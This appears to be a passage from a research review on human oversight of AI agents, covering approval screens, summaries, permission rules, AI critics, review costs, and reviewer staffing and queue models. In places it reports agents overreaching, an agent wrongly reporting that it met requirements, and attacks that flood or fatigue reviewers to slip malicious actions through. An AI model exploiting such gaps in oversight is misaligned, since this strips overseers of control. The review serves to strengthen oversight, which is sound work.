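| Plain prompt | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Organised consequences | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People with fuller screens refused more of everything, but their discrimination also improved at each step. The d′ was 1.3 for the plain prompt, about 1.4 and 1.6 for the two middle screens, and 1.8 for the organised screen.

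Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points from the plain prompt to the log, and by another 8.3 points from the log to the organised screen. But better evidence did not replace time here, because people needed time to read it. Those with the log took more than twice as long as those with the plain prompt and found the work considerably more demanding.

The benefit of organising the facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the organised screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4. The evidence that it saved about five seconds per decision is slightly stronger. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with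 either screen, so a one-sentence summary may be too short for such cases.

The participants were unpaid volunteers, and half of the actions they saw were unsafe. People who rarely see an unsafe action might stop reading the summary. Every summary in the experiment was correct, but in a separate test without participants, the software that produces the summaries detected 107 of 120 violations (89%). If people stopped 76% of unsafe actions when the software detected the violation and none when it didn't, they would stop 68% overall, about the same as with the log. They would probably stop more than that, since they could still read the agent's history, unless they skipped it because the summary was reassuring.

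The software also needs complete records. It detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when the researchers withheld part of the record.

### Summaries of an agent's work

An agent that spends ten minutes browsing the web leaves a long record of steps and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three small studies of how people check such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a system that lists each step its agent takes in a browser.

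In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The researchers then tested three kinds of summary for checking finished answers. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page.

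For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and linked to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original list of steps. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original list of steps | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
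| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging by the averages, participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy with the new display came from rejecting two fewer correct answers, which could easily be chance. The time saving could also be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just larger than chance would explain.

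The marks are a likely reason for the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Hossain and colleagues designed the organised screen in their experiment to avoid this problem by using a record of the agent's actions that the agent could not edit.

### Rules written in advance

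People could also write rules for what an agent may do before it starts, when no requests are interrupting them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that this protected people less than approving each action. The 34 people who approved every action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%), while the 35 who wrote rules let through 148 of 245 (60.4%). After adjustment, the gap was 20 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8 to 32.

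The rules caused little of the damage, since only 15 of the 148 actions went ahead automatically under a rule that allowed them. Participants approved the other 133 themselves, because most of their rules told the assistant to ask. The requests had the same wording in every group, so the rule writers had no less information than the other groups when they approved. The 60.4% also counts the actions their rules had forbidden outright, so it cannot be explained by rule writers seeing only the requests they minded least.

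It is unclear why they approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, but they did not report more control than the other groups. Their stated wishes also did not reliably predict what they approved. Participants had answered questions about some of the same actions before the simulated day, and when the assistant later asked permission for 56 overreaching actions that they had said it should never take, they approved 24.

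A firm rule settles the matter, but it can also block actions the task requires. The participants' "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and 11 required ones. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreaching actions, but 23 of the 35 people chose to be asked. They could not have known this when they wrote the rule. Writing rules did not clearly save time, since the whole process took an average of 129 seconds, compared with 142 for approving everything.

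### Telling reviewers what to look for

Sometimes reviewers have the evidence they need on the screen but are looking for something else. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested this in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, the experiment with 146 participants mentioned earlier. Each participant reviewed code with one of two flaws, then reviewed it again after a warning that it contained a vulnerability. One flaw was SQL injection, a well-known mistake that lets an attacker insert database commands into ordinary input. The other let employees buy a negative number of holidays, so that the company would pay them.

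| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 13 | 15 |
| Negative number of days | 14 of 66 | 7 | 45 |

After the warning, nearly half of those who had missed the textbook flaw found it, but only about one in seven of those who had missed the unfamiliar flaw did. The participants also got a second look at the code, so the extra time may account for some of the improvement. Even with the warning and the second look, two-thirds of the people whose code contained the unfamiliar flaw never found it.

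*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a checklist would add to the effect of the instruction, which participants received before the review. The 150 participants were randomly divided into four groups. The code they reviewed wrote sensitive account details to a log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Instructions | Found the logging flaw | Found the outdated method |
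|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 relevant items | 46% | 68% |

One instruction raised the average share of flaws found from 12% to 54%. The paper describes this as an eightfold increase, which is the change in the odds of finding a flaw. Neither checklist clearly improved on this result, although both had an item pointing to each flaw. Most people who missed the outdated method despite having a checklist attributed this to a lack of knowledge, and an item about weak methods is little help to a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is weak.

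The experiment does not show what reviewers might neglect while they focus on security, because the researchers had removed other problems from the code. In the visual search experiment described earlier, students who saw planted targets of one kind got better at finding only that kind. An instruction that appears on every request may also lose its effect.

Marking suspicious passages gives reviewers more specific guidance than a general instruction. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment at the consulting firm Accenture. The participants, 140 research staff according to Fortune (2024), used ChatGPT drafts to write company profiles. Those with unmarked drafts noticed 17% of the omissions. Those given drafts with likely errors marked and a list of missing information noticed 54%, without taking significantly longer. A third group,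 whose drafts also had marks on passages that were probably correct, noticed 48% and took 43% longer on one profile and 61% longer on the other.

The list of missing information probably helped because readers can't see what a draft leaves out, a problem doctors had when they checked AI-written replies to patients. But the researchers prepared the marks partly by hand to imitate a tool that did not yet exist. Real software would miss some errors and mark some correct passages.

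### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that looks for errors in another model's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which was trained to comment on code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

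In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI model check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The model judged 87.7% of them correctly, while the majority verdict of several people was right for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right for 71.3% and the model for 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

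The researchers then tested ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing them the model's verdict, confidence and explanation made them rely on it too much. Showing them only the search results and quotations the model had found helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that people with the evidence judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly. Accuracy reflects both missed errors and false alarms, so these figures don't show what share of the errors people caught.

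The evidence stopped helping as people got better with practice, and the more leading kinds of help made them do worse. A company that tests an aid on new reviewers could therefore overestimate how much it will help experienced ones.

Recent AI critics catch many errors, but they miss some of the same ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which human readers also struggle to see. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

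*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI critics on astrophysics and machine learning papers without planted errors. For most systems, the panel that assessed the flags judged fewer than one in ten to be clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, and in the leading systems 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These are shares of the flags, not of the correct items, so they measure how much of a reviewer's checking would be wasted. The number of flags also matters. GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on 15 machine learning papers, and although only 12 were clearly false, a reviewer would have had to consider nearly nine per paper.

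A person who sees only an AI reviewer's final verdict can also miss concerns the reviewer raised. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), AI reviewers judged plausible but faulty code changes. In 163 reviews, they named a specific concern about how the code worked but passed the change anyway. However, showing people everything an AI produces slows them down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which reviewers who saw AI-suggested fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. Hiding the fixes until a reviewer asked for them removed the delay.

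### Which aids are worth having

Aids that supply missing facts, such as a file's history, a list of what a draft leaves out, or quotations from outside sources, seem most likely to help reviewers catch errors they otherwise could not. An instruction to look for security problems helps people find errors they already know how to recognise, though it gives them no new facts or skills. Gathering the relevant facts in one place probably saves time and may also help reviewers catch more errors. Ticks, verdicts and explanations from an AI are the riskiest aids, since they can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

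None of these aids removes the need for skill. The people who checked greenhouse gas figures missed most of the errors that broke the accounting rules, even though they had those rules in front of them. A beginner with a full log may approve a bad action because they don't understand the fact that shows it is bad, and an expert with a plain prompt may approve the same action because the prompt leaves that fact out.

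Before relying on a new approval screen, a company could test it with some deliberately wrong summaries, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for future studies. If reviewers approve whatever those summaries make look safe, the screen has sped up their approvals without helping them catch the errors.

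## How the cost of checking compares with the cost of doing the work

Suppose an accountant needs four hours to write a report and one hour to check an AI's version properly. The employer can give the accountant more time to check, hire a more expert accountant or add a second reader, and can still spend less than if the accountant wrote the report. If a proper check takes three and a half hours, adding a second reader makes the AI's version cost more than having the accountant write it. The case for letting software check first is strongest when checking takes almost as long as writing, because the other three remedies all require more expert hours or more expensive ones.

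### When a check is quick and when it isn't

Checking takes the least effort when the reviewer can compare the work with a known answer or run a test that shows whether it is correct. For example, a single test would have revealed that the billing function ignored refunds. But somebody has to think of the right test, and a test won't catch errors in cases it doesn't cover.

At the other extreme, a second radiologist does the same work as the first. Checking work that requires judgement often means repeating it, as when a doctor who checks a drafted diagnosis has to think through the symptoms again. Missing context also adds work, since a reviewer in the invoice case would have to retrace the agent's earlier steps. To find a silent defect, a programmer has to work out what the code should do in situations nobody listed, which is a large part of writing it.

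### 404 minutes of work, 109 minutes of review

*GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), tested AI models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and their estimates of how long each one took averaged 404 minutes. Other experts graded the finished work, and software recorded an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. Grading therefore took about 27% of the estimated time needed to do the work.

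Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated how long a job takes if an expert lets a model try it once, reviews the result and does the whole job personally if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H.

If an expert has a model try a job first, reviews the result, and does the job themselves when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w) × H. M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, H is the time the expert needs to do the job, and w is the share of attempts that are good enough. For w, the researchers used how often graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. R was 109 minutes and H was 404. For GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, w was 39% and M about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time is about 360 minutes, 44 minutes less than doing the job without AI. For the older GPT-4o, with a w of 12.5%, it is 464 minutes,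 an hour more than without AI. Ignoring the model's own time, trying the model first saves time only if w is greater than R/H, which is 27% here.

There are newer figures for model performance but not for review time, which is still 109 minutes in the 2026 conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues. Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models, rates newer models on an adapted version of the test, but it uses Elo points, a relative score that can't be used in the formula. A conference poster for *GDPval* reports that the best model matched or beat the human expert about 74% of the time. This includes ties, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5's 39%, but an employer could reasonably accept work that is as good as an expert's. The table therefore includes the 74% as a third case, with GPT-5's speed and the same review time. It also shows the effect of a second review of equal length.

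| Share of attempts good enough | Expected time with one review | With two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 min | 573 min |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 min | 469 min |
| 74% (best model, counting ties) | 219 min | 328 min |
| 100% (invented) | 113 min | 222 min |
| Expert works without AI | 404 min | 404 min |

With GPT-5, a second review would take more time than the model saves. With the best model on the poster, the employer could have the work reviewed twice and still save more than an hour. Review time also limits the possible gain. If every attempt were good enough but an expert still spent 109 minutes checking each one, the work would go only about 3.6 times as fast.

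### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises work that isn't good enough. The 109 minutes measure how long graders took, not what share of the errors they caught, and two graders agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts rated the GPT-5 attempts that had lost to a human's, and about 3% of their ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. One such mistake that gets past review could outweigh the time saved on many tasks.

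In other respects the formula understates how much time the model saves. It assumes the expert redoes the task whenever a human's version was better, but the most common rating for GPT-5's losing attempts was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only that 29% of the losing attempts, which made up 61% of the total, the expected time would fall from 360 minutes to about 185. However, the reviewer would have to be able to tell a mediocre report from a harmful one.

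The review time could be too high or too low. Graders had to learn someone else's task and compare at least two pieces of work, which takes longer than checking one piece for a task the reviewer set. But they also had a human expert's version for comparison, which a reviewer at an approval step usually lacks. The tasks also came with all the necessary information, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length.

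Models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so the tasks an expert has to redo would take longer than the average 404 minutes. The actual saving from GPT-5 could therefore be less than 44 minutes, or even negative.

### Twice the code at one company

At one software company, output grew faster than the time available to review it. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

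The average active developer made 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The company's total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so there were twice as many changes per reviewer. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. At the recommended 200 lines an hour, reading it would take 18 minutes instead of about 10.

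| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, but that was 68% of a much larger total, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had read the extra changes as closely as the old ones, and the code was no better, their comments should have increased too. However, some approvals without a comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

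AI-written code did not get through review faster either. He and colleagues compared code changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance and drew about 9% more human comments. The company decided which changes got the label, and the AI-written ones may have been more complex in ways the researchers could not measure.

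### What reversions can show

Developers can undo a change that causes trouble with another change, called a reversion. The share of changes that were reversions fell slightly at the company, even though people were reviewing less of the code. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, because if many of the newly unreviewed changes had immediately broken the product, developers would have had to undo them.

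Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. People seldom notice silent defects. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 defects, and 5 of the 20 they miss cause visible failures that lead developers to revert the changes. If reviewers later catch only 15 of 50, but the additional 15 they miss are all silent, missed defects rise from 20 to 35 and there are still 5 reversions.

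Fast growth can also hold down the share of changes that are reverted, because new changes count immediately and their reversions come later. He and colleagues therefore looked for repairs as well. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature, but the researchers lacked the data to tell whether a fix touched the same files. They also estimate that AI use multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and all changes per developer by 1.8. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

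The reversion share may have held steady because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, because the AI-written code had fewer defects, or because the human reviews that disappeared had never caught much. Reviewers may also have missed more defects that no one has found yet. Seeded errors would help the company tell these explanations apart.

### Much more code, a few more releases

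If people can't check code as fast as AI writes it, finished software should increase less than code does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Together, the tools led to 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) but only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install).

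| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Changes submitted for review | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI has not sped up as much. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, and AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it. With the values that best fit the autocomplete figures, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59% if people put no extra effort into that stage. But they chose those values to match the shrinking gains, so the good fit doesn't prove that human effort is the cause.

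The model also includes human tasks besides review, namely coordination and design decisions, and no stage in the table measures time spent reviewing. With autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion while typing, the gains were also smaller for releases than for code.

Demirer and colleagues consider whether AI writes wordier code, which could inflate the number of lines but not the number of commits or releases. Developers might also split their work into smaller pieces, but this would raise the later counts and make the gap look smaller than it is. Some of the gap may be due to delay, since the effect on releases grew gradually after people adopted the tools. A release can also contain more changes than it used to, which a count of releases would miss.

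The number of new apps in app stores grew, but the use of new apps in their first three months did not. The researchers suggest that developers still have to test and polish their apps and find out what users want, or that users take time to discover new apps. More reviewers would not remove either obstacle.

### What developers do when there is too much to review

Developers also respond by checking something that takes less effort to review than the code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents and described four shortcuts these developers take when reviewing the results.

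Some developers judge the agent's plan and assume the agent followed it. Some treat passed tests as proof the code is correct, because reading test results is easier than reading code. Others skim the code or the agent's summary for anything odd. Developers also tend to trust the agent when working with unfamiliar technology. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

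Each shortcut saves time by not checking for some kind of error. Reviewing the plan doesn't show whether the agent followed it, and running tests doesn't catch defects that pass them. Reviewers who trust the agent with unfamiliar code check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake, just as two people can.

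Asking the agent to fix a mistake may not make the next review shorter. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they have to review the code again after each fix because the agent may have changed other parts of it. In one version of the GDPval formula, the expert keeps asking the model to try again until the result is good enough. With GPT-5, this takes an average of 291 minutes, including 2.6 full reviews. Patwardhan and colleagues expect later reviews to be quicker because the expert gets used to the task, which is plausible for a short report but less so for code that changes in several places at once.

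The interviews show that developers take these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how many errors they let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The developers did not use them everywhere. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

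Many of them also made the agent's work easier to check by agreeing on a plan with it before it started and splitting the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Each review then covered fewer files and decisions. This preparation also takes expert time, which the GDPval formula doesn't count because GDPval tasks come with complete instructions. It probably saves time overall when an early wrong assumption would spoil hours of work, but some developers found it hard to predict how much guidance an agent would need, or when giving that guidance would take longer than writing the code.

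## How to size a human approval step

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask users for approval while the agent works, and that a single coding task can trigger dozens of requests. If 50 developers each gave an agent ten tasks a day, and each task took 40 actions, there would be 20,000 actions a day to approve. At 35 seconds each, checking them would take 194 hours, which would occupy about 24 reviewers for a full eight-hour day.

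Suppose instead that software approves most actions and escalates 5% to a person. The number of reviewers needed is then

people = (escalated actions per day × hours per review) ÷ (review hours per person per day).

Some inputs are much better known than others. In the table, "measured" means a team can count the figure in its own logs, although the values here are invented. "Borrowed" means the figure comes from a study of other people, and "guessed" means there is little evidence for it.

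| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 20,000 | Measured |
| Share escalated | 5% | Measured |
| Time per review | 35 seconds or 10 minutes | Borrowed |
| Review hours per person per day | 5 | Guessed |
| Share of actions that are bad | 1% | Guessed |
| Share of bad actions that the software escalates | 90% | Borrowed |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 15%, 70% or 90% | Borrowed, except 90%, which is guessed |

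### Two people or 34

The team has 1,000 actions to review each day. At 35 seconds each, the reviews take about 10 hours and require two people. At 10 minutes each, they take 167 hours and require 34 people.

The 35 seconds comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which the median decision took 33 seconds with one of the two fuller screens and 39 with the other. But staffing depends on the average, which a few slow reviews can raise a lot. If nine reviews in ten take 35 seconds and the tenth takes 10 minutes, the median is still 35 seconds, but the average is 92 seconds and the work would take five people.

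The 10 minutes is close to the 10.8 minutes that programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent on tasks where they caught a silent defect. That time included getting an agent to write and repair the code, so someone who only accepts or rejects finished code might need less.

Assuming that only 5% of actions are escalated may also be optimistic. The fast first stage of Anthropic's automated check flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and 93% of bad ones. At those rates, reviewers would receive about 1,870 actions a day. The team would need four people if each review took 35 seconds, or 63 if each took 10 minutes.

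Refusals create more work. If 180 of the 1,000 escalated actions are bad, and reviewers catch 70% of them and wrongly refuse 14% of the rest, they refuse about 240 actions a day. Someone then has to work out what the agent was trying to do and how to proceed. If each refusal takes five minutes, which is a guess, this adds 20 hours a day, twice as long as the reviews.

Agents that run overnight need reviewers at night. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, which requires at least five people if each works up to five shifts, even when there is almost nothing to review.

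### Bad actions that still get through

Bad actions can get through because the software never escalates them or because a reviewer approves them. If s is the share of bad actions that the software escalates,

bad actions let through = volume × prevalence × [(1 − s) + s × (1 − catch rate)].

With 20,000 actions and a prevalence of 1%, there are 200 bad actions a day.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Let through if software escalates 90% of bad actions | Let through if it escalates 50% |
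|---|---|---|
| 15% | 173 | 185 |
| 70% | 74 | 130 |
| 90% | 38 | 110 |
| 100% | 20 | 100 |

The 15% is close to the result for Anthropic's paid testers, and the 70% is close to the result for Hossain and colleagues' participants with the fuller screens. None of the approval experiments described earlier reached 90%. If the software escalates only half of the bad actions, 100 will get through even if reviewers catch every one they see, so a team should find out what its software misses before it hires more reviewers.

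Raising the catch rate from 70% to 90% would stop another 36 bad actions a day. If that required 10-minute reviews instead of 35-second ones, each additional catch would take more than four extra hours of review. That could be worthwhile for payments or database deletions, but not for mistakes that take a few minutes to undo. There is also no good evidence that 10 minutes would be enough to reach 90%. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught fewer than half of the silent defects.

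The estimated share of bad actions affects the result just as strongly. If only 0.1% of actions are bad but the software still escalates 1,000 a day, the reviewers work the same hours and stop a tenth as many bad actions. They may stop even fewer, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

### What to buy with the next hour

A team with money for more review could compare options by how many more bad actions each would stop per hour of extra pay. The figures below apply the earlier time curve to the queue of 1,000 actions, 180 of them bad. They assume an ordinary reviewer could eventually recognise 80% of the errors and takes two minutes to reach 63% of that ceiling. A second reader spends as long on each action as the first. An expert replaces the ordinary reviewer, works at the same pace, has a ceiling of 95% and costs twice as much.

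| More bad actions stopped per extra hour of pay | Reviews now take 1 minute | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the time per review | 2.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Add a second reader with unrelated gaps in knowledge | 2.3 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Use an expert instead | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

When reviews take only a minute, doubling the time is nearly as good as adding a second reader and much simpler to arrange. At eight minutes, more time adds almost nothing because the reviewer has already found nearly all the errors they can recognise.

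These rankings depend on invented values. If the expert also worked twice as fast, they would stop 3.1 more bad actions per extra hour at one minute per review and become the best option in the first column.

The team could also escalate fewer actions and spend the same total time reviewing them, which helps most when reviewers are rushed. Suppose it stops reviewing the half of the queue that the software rates safest and doubles the time for each action in the other half. If reviews now take one minute, this stops more errors as long as the dropped half contains less than 38% of the bad actions in the queue. At four minutes the limit is 12%, and at eight minutes it is 2%.

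Escalating more actions at random would achieve little. If 20 of the 19,000 actions that the software approved are bad, a person who spends a minute on each approved action would stop a bad one about every 50 hours.

Improving the approval screen may help more than any of these changes. Hossain and colleagues' participants stopped 45% of unsafe actions with a plain prompt and 76% with the screen that organised the consequences, which took 17 seconds longer. In this queue, the better screen would stop about 55 more bad actions for less than five extra hours of review, or about 12 per extra hour. Half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe, so the gain in ordinary work could be much smaller, and someone has to build the software.

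A team can test these options on errors its own reviewers have missed. It could plant 300 errors, collect the ones that reviewers approve and divide them at random into three groups. Colleagues of the same grade would check one group at the normal pace, other colleagues of that grade would check the second with no time limit, and experts would check the third. The errors need to be mixed with correct actions, or everyone would know to reject them. If colleagues catch many of the errors at the normal pace, a second reader is worth adding. If only the experts do, the reviewers lack the knowledge to catch them. If even the experts approve the errors, the screen probably leaves out information they need.

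This test measures how many of the first check's misses a second check catches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the value of any second check.

### How long an action waits

Agents can still wait hours for approval when there are just enough reviewers to do the work. A queue builds up whenever several actions arrive at once, and reviewers who are nearly always busy have little spare time to clear it.

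*Queue & AI* (2026) models human attention as a queue with a single server, meaning one person or team that handles one task at a time. In the simplest version of such a queue, actions arrive at random and most reviews are short while a few are long. If reviews take up a share u of the available time, then

average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × average review time.

| Share of time in use | Average wait, in review times | With 35-second reviews | With 10-minute reviews |
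|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 35 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 5 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 11 minutes | 3.2 hours |

In the staffing example, two people have 10 hours for 9.7 hours of reviews, so they are busy 97% of the time. If they share one queue, the standard formula for two servers gives a long-run average wait of about 10 minutes. A third reviewer would cut that to 14 seconds. With two reviewers, waits would be shorter than the long-run average in a five-hour day that starts with an empty queue, but the reviewers would have almost no spare time to catch up after a busy hour.

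*Queue & AI* also notes that waits depend on how much review times vary. In the queue where nine reviews in ten last 35 seconds and the tenth lasts 10 minutes, actions would wait an average of 30 minutes for a single reviewer who is busy 90% of the time, because short requests get stuck behind long ones. Giving the long reviews to someone else would let most agents continue much sooner.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, compares the average wait for review with how long someone can still undo the action without extra cost. If the wait is longer, the design requires the team to add reviewers, escalate fewer actions or block the action. When nobody can review an action in time, the system refuses it automatically.

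Some actions wait far longer than average, so an average wait within the limit is not enough. With 35-second reviews and one reviewer who is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is about 5 minutes, but 7% of actions wait more than 15. If the system refused actions after 15 minutes, it would refuse roughly 70 of 1,000 actions a day without review. Approving them automatically would be worse, because an attacker could get a bad action through by filling the queue.

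### Limits on attention

The staffing formula treats two people who each review 500 actions as equivalent to 20 people who each review 50. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) models how fatigue could make the results differ. Under the fatigue formula described earlier, a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 actions would catch about 27% of the dangerous ones if given 500 to review. If the same 1,000 actions were split among 34 reviewers, each would review about 29 and catch nearly all of the dangerous ones.

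These figures come from a model, not from real reviewers. The formula overestimates the accuracy of fresh reviewers, who also make mistakes. It may underestimate the accuracy of tired ones, since airport screeners got only slightly worse during a session, although Anthropic's testers got much worse. A team should therefore compare its own reviewers' early and late catch rates before it adopts a daily limit.

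Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. When the software escalated 88% of harmless actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack's chance of success stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, then began to rise.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the queue exceeds a limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Without such a rule, reviewers are likely to spend less time on each action as the queue grows.

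*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the hours an institution spends reviewing AI output, for example at 100 a week, and shows that the share people review must then fall towards zero if demand keeps growing. A team that can review 1,000 actions a day covers 5% of 20,000 actions but only 2.5% of 40,000. Unless bad actions become easier for software to pick out, more of them will go through unreviewed.

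### Agents with the same accuracy can need different amounts of review

The number of actions a team has to escalate depends partly on whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. The study accepted answers above a confidence threshold and counted the rest as escalated to a person.

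If c is the share that goes through, a is the accuracy of those answers and h is the share of escalated cases that people get right, the overall accuracy is

c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Chatrath and colleagues chose a threshold for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if they could be 95% confident that the combined accuracy would be at least 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
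|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases escalated to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

At 1,000 cases a day and 10 minutes per review, the team would need 14 reviewers with GPT-5.4 and 10 with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Judging from the figures, about 84% of its unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

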